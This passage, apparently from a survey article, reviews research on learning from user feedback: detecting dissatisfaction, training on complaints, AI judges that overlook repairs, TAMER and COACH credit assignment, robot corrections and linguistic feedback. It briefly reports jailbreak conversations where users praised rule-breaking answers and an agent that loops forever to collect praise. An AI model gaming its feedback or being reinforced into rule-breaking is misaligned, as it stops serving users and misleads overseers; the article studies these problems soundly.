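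Newer models than GPT-4o-mini would presumably match annotators' labels better, but they still have trouble telling whether the user was actually unhappy. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 824 messages from people who had themselves marked which of ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer. The researchers scored each detector by how well it ranked those messages above the others, on a scale where random guessing gets 17.8% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. GPT-5.1 reached about 26% from the user's message alone, and the best detectors reached about 33%. One of the best, a small network trained on the task, did almost as well when it saw only the assistant's answer (32%) as when it saw only the user's reply (33%).

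The errors in this test are understandable. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Some detectors caught the dissatisfaction only when they could compare this reply with the user's previous message. Another user received advice on a search function and replied with a line of code, and GPT-5.1 misclassified this ordinary change of topic as dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, at 107 conversations, but the low scores are plausible because an unhappy user may write nothing that shows it. A follow-up alone is also weak evidence of dissatisfaction. In a pilot study, *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported that 30% of their conversations with follow-ups had failed, against 12% of those without. One participant sent 16 follow-ups and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5.

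### Which prompts lead to praise

Praise is easy to recognize, but developers who collect it get an unrepresentative sample of conversations. Liu and colleagues used an existing rubric to rate prompts from LMSYS and WildChat on seven qualities, including how specific and how complex they were. From each collection, they rated about a thousand prompts that led to praise, a thousand that led to complaints and a thousand chosen at random. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, they averaged 0.33, slightly above the random ones.

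This is probably because LMSYS comes from a website where people go to test models against each other. Many of the praised answers there came from jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, and users praised the model to keep it going. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones. Refusals made up less than 3% of the assistants' answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so people were mostly complaining about poor answers rather than refusals.

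### Training on complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran Mixtral over all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 examples of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. They then fine-tuned models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. With GPT-4 as judge, the largest tuned model beat its untuned version in 78% of comparisons. However, the untuned version had never learned to chat, and tuning on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave a win rate of 75%, so only about three percentage points are attributable to the praise.

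Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints, which are more common and carry more detail. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the user's original request. In one version it saw only the request. In another it also saw the old answer and the complaint. As a control, it wrote new answers to 20,000 requests chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B, on each set of new answers and tested them on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. These are the results with data from WildChat:

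| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results for both models on MTBench. It gave the worst results on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. The LMSYS data produced the same losses on WildBench, and a gain on MTBench for Vicuna only. Most of the improvement in the table comes from copying a stronger model rather than from feedback.

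Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the prompt. This seems right as a description of the training data, which pairs "write to the client" with an answer to "write to the client, formally, in one paragraph". From such pairs, the model learns to add requirements that the next user may not have.

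### Repairs that AI judges overlook

In their 2026 reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are a strong signal and that the usual evaluations fail to show this. To test this on answers with known faults, they took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on mathematics and programming, and had a language model damage each one in four ways. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a piece of logic. In one example, the original answer gave a database command that deletes inactive users, and the damaged version deletes all users. The same model then wrote a short, casual complaint like one a real user might type.

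Two other models tried to repair the answers, with and without the complaint. The larger one, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the damaged answers with the complaint and 86.3% without it. In another 1,000 cases from the real conversations described earlier, including the complaint raised the share of answers fixed by 19 percentage points for the larger model and 27 for the smaller. Vaguer complaints helped less. For the smaller model, a complaint that explained the fix added about 32 percentage points on the damaged answers, one that only named the problem added about 17, and one that only said the answer was wrong added about 10.

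The researchers then asked a strong AI judge to choose the better revision, without showing it the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the revision made without the complaint by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller, with the rest ties. That could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed it and the other had not. In those cases, the judge chose the revision that fixed the problem 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions of real answers and 54% of the time for the smaller model's.

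The judge could spot a fault when it was the only difference between two answers. When it compared an original answer with the damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It failed when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have rewarded these. Judges also did worse on faults they couldn't have found themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time on questions where it could make the repair unaided, and 72% where it had needed the complaint.

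One weakness in the evidence from real conversations is that repairs were measured by a second AI judge, which did see the complaint. This judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on real answers, with a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 on the damaged answers. The 34% figure depends on knowing which real answers were repaired, so it may be quite far off. The result on damaged answers is much more reliable, and there the main judge still failed to choose the larger model's repaired answer in 45% of the relevant cases.

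The other weak point is that the researchers used only the half or so of the real complaints that had passed their filter for generally applicable feedback. The filter's instructions give "Make it shorter" as an example of feedback to discard, so the filter would also discard "Too long", and probably "Make it formal" and the remark about Osaka, which concerns one user's client. The researchers had already removed all praise, so probably none of the remarks about the email would remain. The high repair rates are for complaints about errors and omissions, where feedback is most likely to help everyone.

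### Learning from the next message without a classifier

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid sorting messages at all. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can usually improve an answer once it has seen the user's reaction. It takes the conversation so far (x), the answer the assistant gave (y) and the user's next message (o). The model goes through the answer token by token, a token being a word or part of a word, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each one. It then does this again with the user's next message added to the prompt, under a note that this is a future message to use as a guide. The training signal for token i is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

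A(i) = log( π(token i, given x, o and the earlier tokens) / π(token i, given x and the earlier tokens) )

Here π is the policy. Suppose the email begins with "Hey", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.02 after seeing "Make it formal". The signal is log(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely. If the client's name has the same probability both times, its signal is log(1) = 0, which doesn't push its probability up or down. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would have done with more information.

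The researchers show a case very close to this one. A user asked for an email to a teammate and then for a rewrite in a formal, professional tone. Words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strongly negative signals. When the user asked for a similar email and followed up with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout. The weather question would presumably also produce signals close to zero. Both cases come from a set of 24 illustrations, in which unrelated messages sometimes produced weakly positive signals.

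Finding the relevant remarks is only part of the problem. "Make it formal" is an instruction about one email, but the method turns it into a general tendency. Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the model will write more formally when the user needs help with work emails in future. That may well be a benefit in an assistant that adapts to a single person, which they also tested with simulated users. In a model that everyone shares, however, the method mistakenly stores an instruction as a preference.

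The researchers also connect the method to reward functions. They assume users choose their messages much as in reward-rational choice, and the model updates on the message like a perfect Bayesian. The log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, then equals the user's reward for that answer minus a normalizing term. They call these assumptions idealized, and complaints show why. A user who writes "I said YES or NO only" has probably just received a long answer, so a perfect Bayesian who read the complaint would become more confident that the answer was long. The method instead penalizes the extra words because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance on what to write.

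The benchmark changes were mostly small. These are the scores of one model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on about 14,000 conversations from WildChat:

| Benchmark | Before | Curated chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, AI judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding, AI judge) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing, AI judge) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
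| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Gains of around one point on a single training run are weak evidence, but the pattern across benchmarks is consistent enough that the method probably extracts something useful. The method doesn't need a classifier, but it worked better on the curated chats, which came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of WildChat.

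Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. If a user thanks the model for an answer that breaks its rules, the thanks are relevant to the answer and could reinforce it. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they haven't tested this. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate extraction step and draws two signals from each reply, an evaluation of the answer and directions on what to change. Developers could at least add a check at a step like that.

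### Disagreements about feedback and about measurement

Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues observed much the same thing, though they appear to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers. When the model was given only the original request, answers written with the complaint beat answers written from scratch in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. Both tests used the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from how they were judged.

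Answers written with the complaint in view won no more than half of their comparisons, perhaps because of how the comparison was designed. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint together with the weaker model's old answer and may have stayed too close to that answer, whereas the competing answer was written from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the model the old answer in both conditions, which isolates the effect of the complaint much better.

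Jin and colleagues provide some independent evidence that how valuable feedback appears depends on whether the judge has information about the user. They trained one model on answers rewritten using users' feedback and another on answers rewritten from scratch. An AI judge that was given each user's earlier conversations compared both models with ChatGPT's original answers. The model trained with feedback won 52.0% of the time, and the other won 46.3%. On two standard benchmarks, where the judge had no information about the user, the two models differed by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

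However, a judge who doesn't know about the complaint can still be right. The vegan user's correction to the pasta recipe would probably make the answer worse for most other people, so this part of the dispute is about the feedback itself. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without checking whether they applied to anyone else, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of theirs for failing that check. Filtering raised the gain from Jin and colleagues' method from 2.5 points to 23.4, as scored by the judge that had information about the users. However, they filtered with reward models, which may favour the same answers as the judge.

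I therefore think the losses on WildBench mostly reflect which complaints went into the training data. A judge's preference for polished answers could explain some of the gap, but a fall from 51.7 to 31.8 is probably too large for it to explain entirely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues can't settle this because they only revised answers and didn't train a model on the revisions. The obvious experiment is to train one model on complaints selected with their filter and another on unfiltered complaints, then test both on tasks that a program can check.

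## Working out what a remark refers to

Once a system has found a remark that reacts to its behaviour, it still has to work out what the remark refers to. Suppose a household robot turns towards a table, rolls forward and lifts a cup, and its owner says "good". The owner could be praising any of the three actions. The owner might mean that the lift was good by any standard, or only that it was better than yesterday's, when the robot dropped the cup. The remark might also be about what the robot should do next, as in "good, keep going".

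"Good" is just as unclear after a four-paragraph email. It could refer to the tone or the proposed meeting, or mean that the user is ready to move on. But many of the experiments on these questions use robots and simulated animals, which act continuously while a person watches.

### Spreading praise over recent actions

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions earned a reward. It is hard in a game like chess, where the only reward comes at the end. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argue that an attentive trainer makes it much easier, because the trainer can foresee an action's long-term effects and comment on it within moments. In their method, TAMER, the agent treats praise or criticism as a label on what it has just done. It learns to predict how much praise each action would get in each situation, then picks the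 action with the highest prediction.

An agent that acts several times a second may have taken other actions before the trainer responds to one. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. TAMER therefore divides each reward among the recent actions, giving each action a share equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

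Suppose that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely and that each of the robot's actions takes 0.3 seconds. The owner says "good", worth 1 point, just as the lift ends:

| Action | Seconds before "good" | Part inside the 0.2–0.8 window | Share of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 seconds | 0.17 |
| Roll | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 seconds | 0.50 |
| Turn | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.33 |

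The lift gets the smallest share because most of it was too recent for the owner to have reacted to. If the owner says "good" again 0.3 seconds later, the second point gives 0.50 to the lift, 0.33 to the roll and nothing to the turn. The agent adds the credits from separate rewards, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains, so the totals are 0.67 for the lift, 0.83 for the roll and 0.33 for the turn.

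These shares depend heavily on the assumed delay. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version of the method, tested a window of 0.28 to 4 seconds. With that window, the roll's share of the first "good" would fall from half to about 8%, and most of the credit would go to whatever the robot did before it turned. Credit from a single remark can easily go to the wrong action. Over many remarks, the errors partly cancel out unless two actions always occur together.

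### Praise depends on what the learner did before

TAMER works best if an action earns the same praise whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected that praise varies, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by recruiting people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

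The researchers had scripted all the dog's movements. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells. Another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. These are the ratings of its first step in that round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
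|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose trampling the green cells is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the best route 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually tramples the green cells and −4 for one that usually takes the best route.

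The ratings support this only in part. A dog that repeats the roundabout route has an advantage of 0, yet participants punished it at least as much on average as the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they compared its route with the best one, or lost patience with a dog that never improved. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's record, but it doesn't establish the exact formula.

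The researchers used the advantage to design another method, COACH, in which praise makes recent actions more likely and criticism makes them less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. TAMER instead treats each reward as a measurement of what the action is worth, so weak praise can lower its estimate. In one demonstration, a trainer taught a robot running TAMER to stay still near a ball, using a rapid burst of rewards, and to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, and it moved forward. One reward was so much less than the earlier burst that the estimate for staying still fell below the estimate for moving.

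COACH also lets the trainer indicate how far back a reward should reach. With the researchers' settings, credit halved about every half second going back from an ordinary reward, and about every four minutes from a stronger one. The trainer used the stronger reward after leading the robot to a cylinder with a ball, so that it covered the whole trip. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did the training, so newcomers might do worse.

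Both methods apply a reward to past actions, but some people also use rewards to encourage future ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. They found that people rewarded the robot for what it had done and also to steer what it did next. If the robot's software applies every reward to past actions, this encouragement will reinforce whatever the robot happened to be doing. Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to take guidance as well as rewards, and in a second user study it improved significantly on several measures of learning. It therefore seems worth giving people a separate way to say what should happen next.

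### Why maximizing praise can produce loops

If praise were an ordinary reward, the best policy would be to collect as much of it as possible. Suppose the virtual dog starts three steps from the goal. The trainer gives 10 points for each step towards it and takes away 5 for each step back, and the session ends when the dog arrives. Walking straight there earns 30 points. Stepping forward and back earns 5 points each time and can go on forever, so a dog that maximizes its total never arrives. Making later rewards count for less may not stop this. Even if a reward counts for 10% less for each step of delay, looping forever is worth about 29 points and walking straight to the goal about 27.

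The trainer has acted reasonably, since each reward is a fair comment on a single step. MacGlashan and colleagues report that treating human feedback as a reward function often creates such loops, and they cite an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues on whether teachers use reward and punishment as reinforcement or as communication. If praise is communication, the trainer is using the first 10 points to tell the dog that the step was right, and the dog gains nothing by repeating the step for more praise.

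TAMER avoids the loop by considering only the predicted reward for the next action. That reward is 10 for a step forward and −5 for a step back, so the dog always steps forward. Maximizing feedback has still worked in some settings. MacGlashan and colleagues mention a prosthetic arm controller and a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room, though the chat-room researchers had difficulty because users gave less feedback over time.

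### What silence means

TAMER doesn't update when the trainer says nothing. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped because they are satisfied. This is cautious, but it discards the information that silence carries when a trainer has regular habits.

SABL, a method by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, uses that information. MacGlashan and colleagues describe it as treating feedback as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wants, with adjustable settings for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. If a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, criticizes 20% of wrong ones and otherwise stays silent, silence follows 20% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. For a learner that began with even odds, silence then lowers the probability that the action was correct to 0.2. If the trainer instead praises 20% of correct actions and criticizes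 80% of wrong ones, silence raises that probability to 0.8.

But a trainer's habits change. Several earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they are tired or because the learner no longer needs it. Suppose the first trainer now praises only 5% of correct actions. Silence then follows 95% of correct actions and still follows 80% of wrong ones, so silence is now very slight evidence that an action was correct. A learner that kept the old figures would mistake a satisfied trainer's silence for criticism and might abandon behaviour it had already learned. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL assumes that feedback doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves, so it has no direct way to represent this change.

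Chat assistants have less to go on, because an assistant may not have enough past feedback from a user to estimate that person's habits.

### Pushes that change more than the person meant

People who physically correct a robot have a related problem, because a push affects several aspects of its movement at once. If a robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside, the push will probably also raise the arm a little or tilt the cup.

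Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the robot's aims as a list of features, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop, with a weight for how much each one matters. After a push, the robot estimates the path the person wanted by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

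Here α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and the push increases the distance from the laptop by 0.6 and the height by 0.2, the weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on height by 0.1. The robot will now carry cups higher, although nobody wanted that.

Learning from pushes is still much better than ignoring them. In a study with ten people, a robot that used this kind of rule took less force and time to correct than one that gave way to each push and then returned to its plan. Participants rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot.

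To reduce accidental learning, Losey and colleagues assume that each push is about one feature, and update only the feature that changed most. In the laptop example, the robot would learn about distance and leave height alone. They tested this on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same results.

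Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high, or one that carried it too high and at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method disturbed the angle's weight less but learned the height less well. Some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, which would have made the robot update the angle instead of the height.

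In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with the one-at-a-time rule, and participants thought it was less likely to learn the wrong thing. The rule made no significant difference to how hard or how long participants pushed. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, and this may have influenced the ratings.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

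Both update rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it has a feature for height but none for laptops, a push away from the laptop can only teach it something false about height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, address this by checking how well the known features explain each push. They use the rationality parameter β, but estimate it afresh for each push:

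β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

In this formula, |u|² is the squared strength of the actual push, |u*|² is the squared strength of the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of joints, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so the two strengths are close and β is high. Someone who pushes sideways to clear the laptop may also lower the arm slightly, but a gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so β is low. With seven joints, λ = 1 and a push of squared strength 10, β is 3.5 if the gentlest equivalent has squared strength 9, and 0.5 if it has squared strength 3.

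The robot then applies the earlier update rule, but multiplies the change by a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that a known feature explains the push. It learns almost as much as before when β is high and almost nothing when β is low. To calibrate this, the researchers told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. They then calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list, and found that it was significantly higher when the feature was included.

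In the main user study, 12 people corrected the robot on four cup-carrying tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting, its movement stayed significantly closer to what participants wanted when it estimated β than when β was fixed. In the other two tasks there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push its features can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

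The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, though the robot had no feature for distance from the body. When the arm started from one position, β was low for every explanation, as it should have been. When it started from another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, which was a known feature, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced this confidence but did not eliminate it. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse with more flexible models, because some explanation can be fitted to almost anything a person does. The problem is presumably severe in the large neural networks that serve as reward models for chat assistants.

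### Careless people and missing features

A low β also doesn't show why the fit is poor. The owner may have pushed carelessly, or the robot may lack the feature they care about. If the push was careless, the robot should mostly ignore it and wait for a better one. But if a feature is missing, the robot should ask what the owner wants or learn the new feature, because otherwise the owner will have to push the arm away from the laptop every time.

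The robot's definition of a feature can also differ from the person's. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so by its measure the best movement was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural, and a single demonstration like this looked like a poor attempt. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They suggest that when every explanation fits badly, a robot working jointly with someone should stop and ask, while one receiving occasional corrections might ignore the input. Ignoring it is risky if the person keeps making the same correction.

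Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a feature the robot lacks and one it has learned that fails in a new setting. Suppose a vase stood on the laptop throughout training and someone then moves the laptop. The robot can't tell from its training whether to avoid the laptop or the vase. If it learned a new feature every time this happened, its list of features would keep growing and start to include accidental patterns. Lourenço and colleagues instead use the person's pushes to work out which objects an existing feature depends on, then train it on artificial examples with the objects in new positions. The robot asks the person for new data only when the feature is missing. However, the method takes a low β to mean that the robot's features are at fault, so a careless push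 could set off an unnecessary repair.

Repeated corrections could help separate these cases. Careless pushes should vary in direction, while a missing feature should produce a similar push each time the arm nears the laptop. The BEE method already relies on this regularity. But consistent pushes can also be unintentional. The simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body kept making the same mistake, and a robot that relied on consistency would have learned it.

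### Remarks that name the feature

A person can avoid much of this ambiguity by saying what they mean. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to learn from sentences such as "move farther from the stove". They first collected pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. They used these to train a network to represent movements and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's list to a movement's list gives the list for the improved movement.

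The robot infers from each sentence that the person prefers the improved movement to the one they saw. It also infers that they prefer the improved movement to those that other sentences would have produced, because the person could have mentioned speed or height but chose to mention the stove. In simulation, the network matched sentences to the right direction of change in 84.9% of test cases in one environment and 82.9% in another. In tests with real people, the method got 23.9% higher ratings than learning from comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Some advantage was likely, because a comparison requires a person to watch two movements and yields at most one bit of information.

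For written answers, researchers can now use language models to guess what a remark refers to without a list of features. The 2026 method of Kleine Buening and colleagues assigns credit by meaning instead of timing. For example, it counted "Make it formal" against the word "Hey". The method should work well for a complaint that describes the problem, but much less well for a remark that only says "good", which gives little basis for crediting one word over another.

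An assistant can also ask what the user meant, though people would soon tire of a question after every remark. Asking makes most sense when the possible meanings call for different actions. If "Too long" could refer to the email or to its sentences, a question may prevent a wasted rewrite. If "good" could refer to the tone or the proposed meeting, the assistant can leave the draft alone either way, but a developer who wants to train on the remark still doesn't know what the user was praising.

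## Separating evaluations, instructions and descriptions

What a remark refers to also affects what a learner can conclude from it. "Good job" concerns something the learner did, "Top left would have been better" concerns something it could have done, and "Yellow is bad" is true or false regardless of what the learner did. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that use all three kinds of remark to estimate a single reward function.

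### A sentiment and a target

The learners play a game in which a robot collects coloured shapes, and only the teacher can see how many points each shape is worth. A learner splits each remark into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive the remark is, and a target, which is what the remark is about. These examples come from real players:

| Kind of remark | Example | Sentiment | Target |
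|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | −10 | Everything the robot just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in the top left corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Yellow objects in general |

An imperative remark in this scheme is a command that comes too late to obey, because the robot has already moved.

The learner then assumes that the sentiment reflects how much the teacher values the target:

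sentiment = f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + … + noise

Here w₁ is the value of the first feature to the teacher, and f₁ is that feature's share of the target. The learner uses Bayesian linear regression. It starts with an estimate of 0, give or take 5, for every value and adjusts the estimates after each remark to fit its sentiment.

Suppose the robot collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher says "Good job" with a sentiment of 6. The remark is evaluative, so it applies to everything the robot collected, with a share of 0.75 for pink squares and 0.25 for yellow circles. With the researchers' settings, the learner now values pink squares at about 7.0 and yellow circles at about 2.3, because the yellow circle gets some credit just for being collected.

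A later description can correct this. If the teacher adds "Yellow circles are bad" with a sentiment of −6, the value of yellow circles drops to −5.8. The value of pink squares rises to 9.6, although the teacher didn't mention them, because they alone now explain the earlier praise.

Suppose a learner with no earlier feedback hears "Top left would have been better", with a sentiment of 6, and the top left corner holds three blue triangles and two pink squares. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the learner values blue triangles at 6.7 and pink squares at 4.4. This calculation ignores what the robot actually collected, which wastes some information because "better" compares two corners. If the robot had also collected two pink squares, the comparison would provide no evidence about the value of pink squares, but the learner would still raise it.

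The same split would keep "Too long" from counting against the email's friendly tone, because a learner that treats the remark as descriptive lowers only the value it assigns to length. The Osaka remark doesn't clearly fit the scheme, because it describes the world and these learners only estimate values.

### How people taught in the game

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people online and paired them as teachers and learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer the robot around a field of 20 objects, and the teacher then wrote the learner a message, with no time limit. The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages. A classifier found evaluative remarks in 63% of rounds, descriptive remarks in 34% and imperative remarks in 6%. Some rounds contained more than one kind.

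Teachers tended to describe at first and evaluate later, when the learner was doing well. This makes sense, because a learner who has done nothing right gives a teacher little to praise. When learners scored poorly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing. Teachers probably gave few instructions because spelling out the best route is harder than saying which shapes are good. The proportions could easily be different for writing tasks, where an instruction can be as short as "Make it formal."

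The researchers then tested three artificial learners. The literal learner uses the regression described above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats merely naming something, as in "pink circles", as praise, and after each remark it lowers the values of the features the teacher didn't mention. The neural learner is a small network that the researchers trained on the human games to predict the teacher's values directly.

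With 148 new people as teachers, the pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, the neural learner 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but unlike the artificial learners, they could see their scores. The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. When the researchers gave the learners only descriptive remarks from the original games, the pragmatic learner reached 58.2% on new levels and the literal learner 40.6%.

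These assumptions suit a game in which teachers mostly name things worth collecting, but they could cause mistakes elsewhere. A learner that treated neutral-sounding remarks as praise might take the correction about Osaka as a sign that the user likes reading about Osaka.

### How long the AI will act alone

Most of the same researchers, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, later asked why a person would choose one kind of remark over another. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "Blue is worth −2".

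The instruction fixes an action, so a tourist who follows it literally takes that mushroom if it is there and picks at random if it isn't. Given the description, the tourist instead rules out every reward function that gives blue a different value, then chooses the mushroom that looks best under those that remain.

In the model, the guide picks whichever remark will earn the tourist the most:

U(remark) = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

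U_present is the reward the guide expects from the tourist's choice in the patch they are both looking at. U_future is the average reward the guide expects in patches the tourist will visit alone. The horizon H is the number of choices the tourist will make, including the present one.

Suppose a user can tell an assistant either "Start with 'Dear Ms Sato'" or "I prefer formal greetings". The instruction is worth 2 for this email, but only 0.5 on average for later ones, which go to other people. The description is worth 1.5 for this email, since the assistant may not choose exactly the right greeting, and 1 for later emails.

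| Emails the assistant will write (H) | Utility of the instruction | Utility of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The researchers found the same pattern in simulations. At a horizon of one (H = 1), instructions produced the highest possible average reward. Descriptions came close when each patch had only three mushrooms, because a single feature often picks out the best of three, but they fell further behind in larger patches. At longer horizons, descriptions produced higher rewards than instructions, because an instruction is useless in a patch without the mushroom it names, while a feature's value is the same in every patch. In one simulated case, a speaker with a long horizon described green mushrooms even though this did not affect the current choice.

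The researchers tested whether people behave this way by having each participant advise 28 tourists. Every tourist visited one, two or four patches, and participants could see only the first. They chose each remark from menus of instructions and descriptions. The 99 people who passed the comprehension and attention checks gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts.

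Participants departed from the model in one way, by almost always choosing a true description over an exaggerated one. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward will sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

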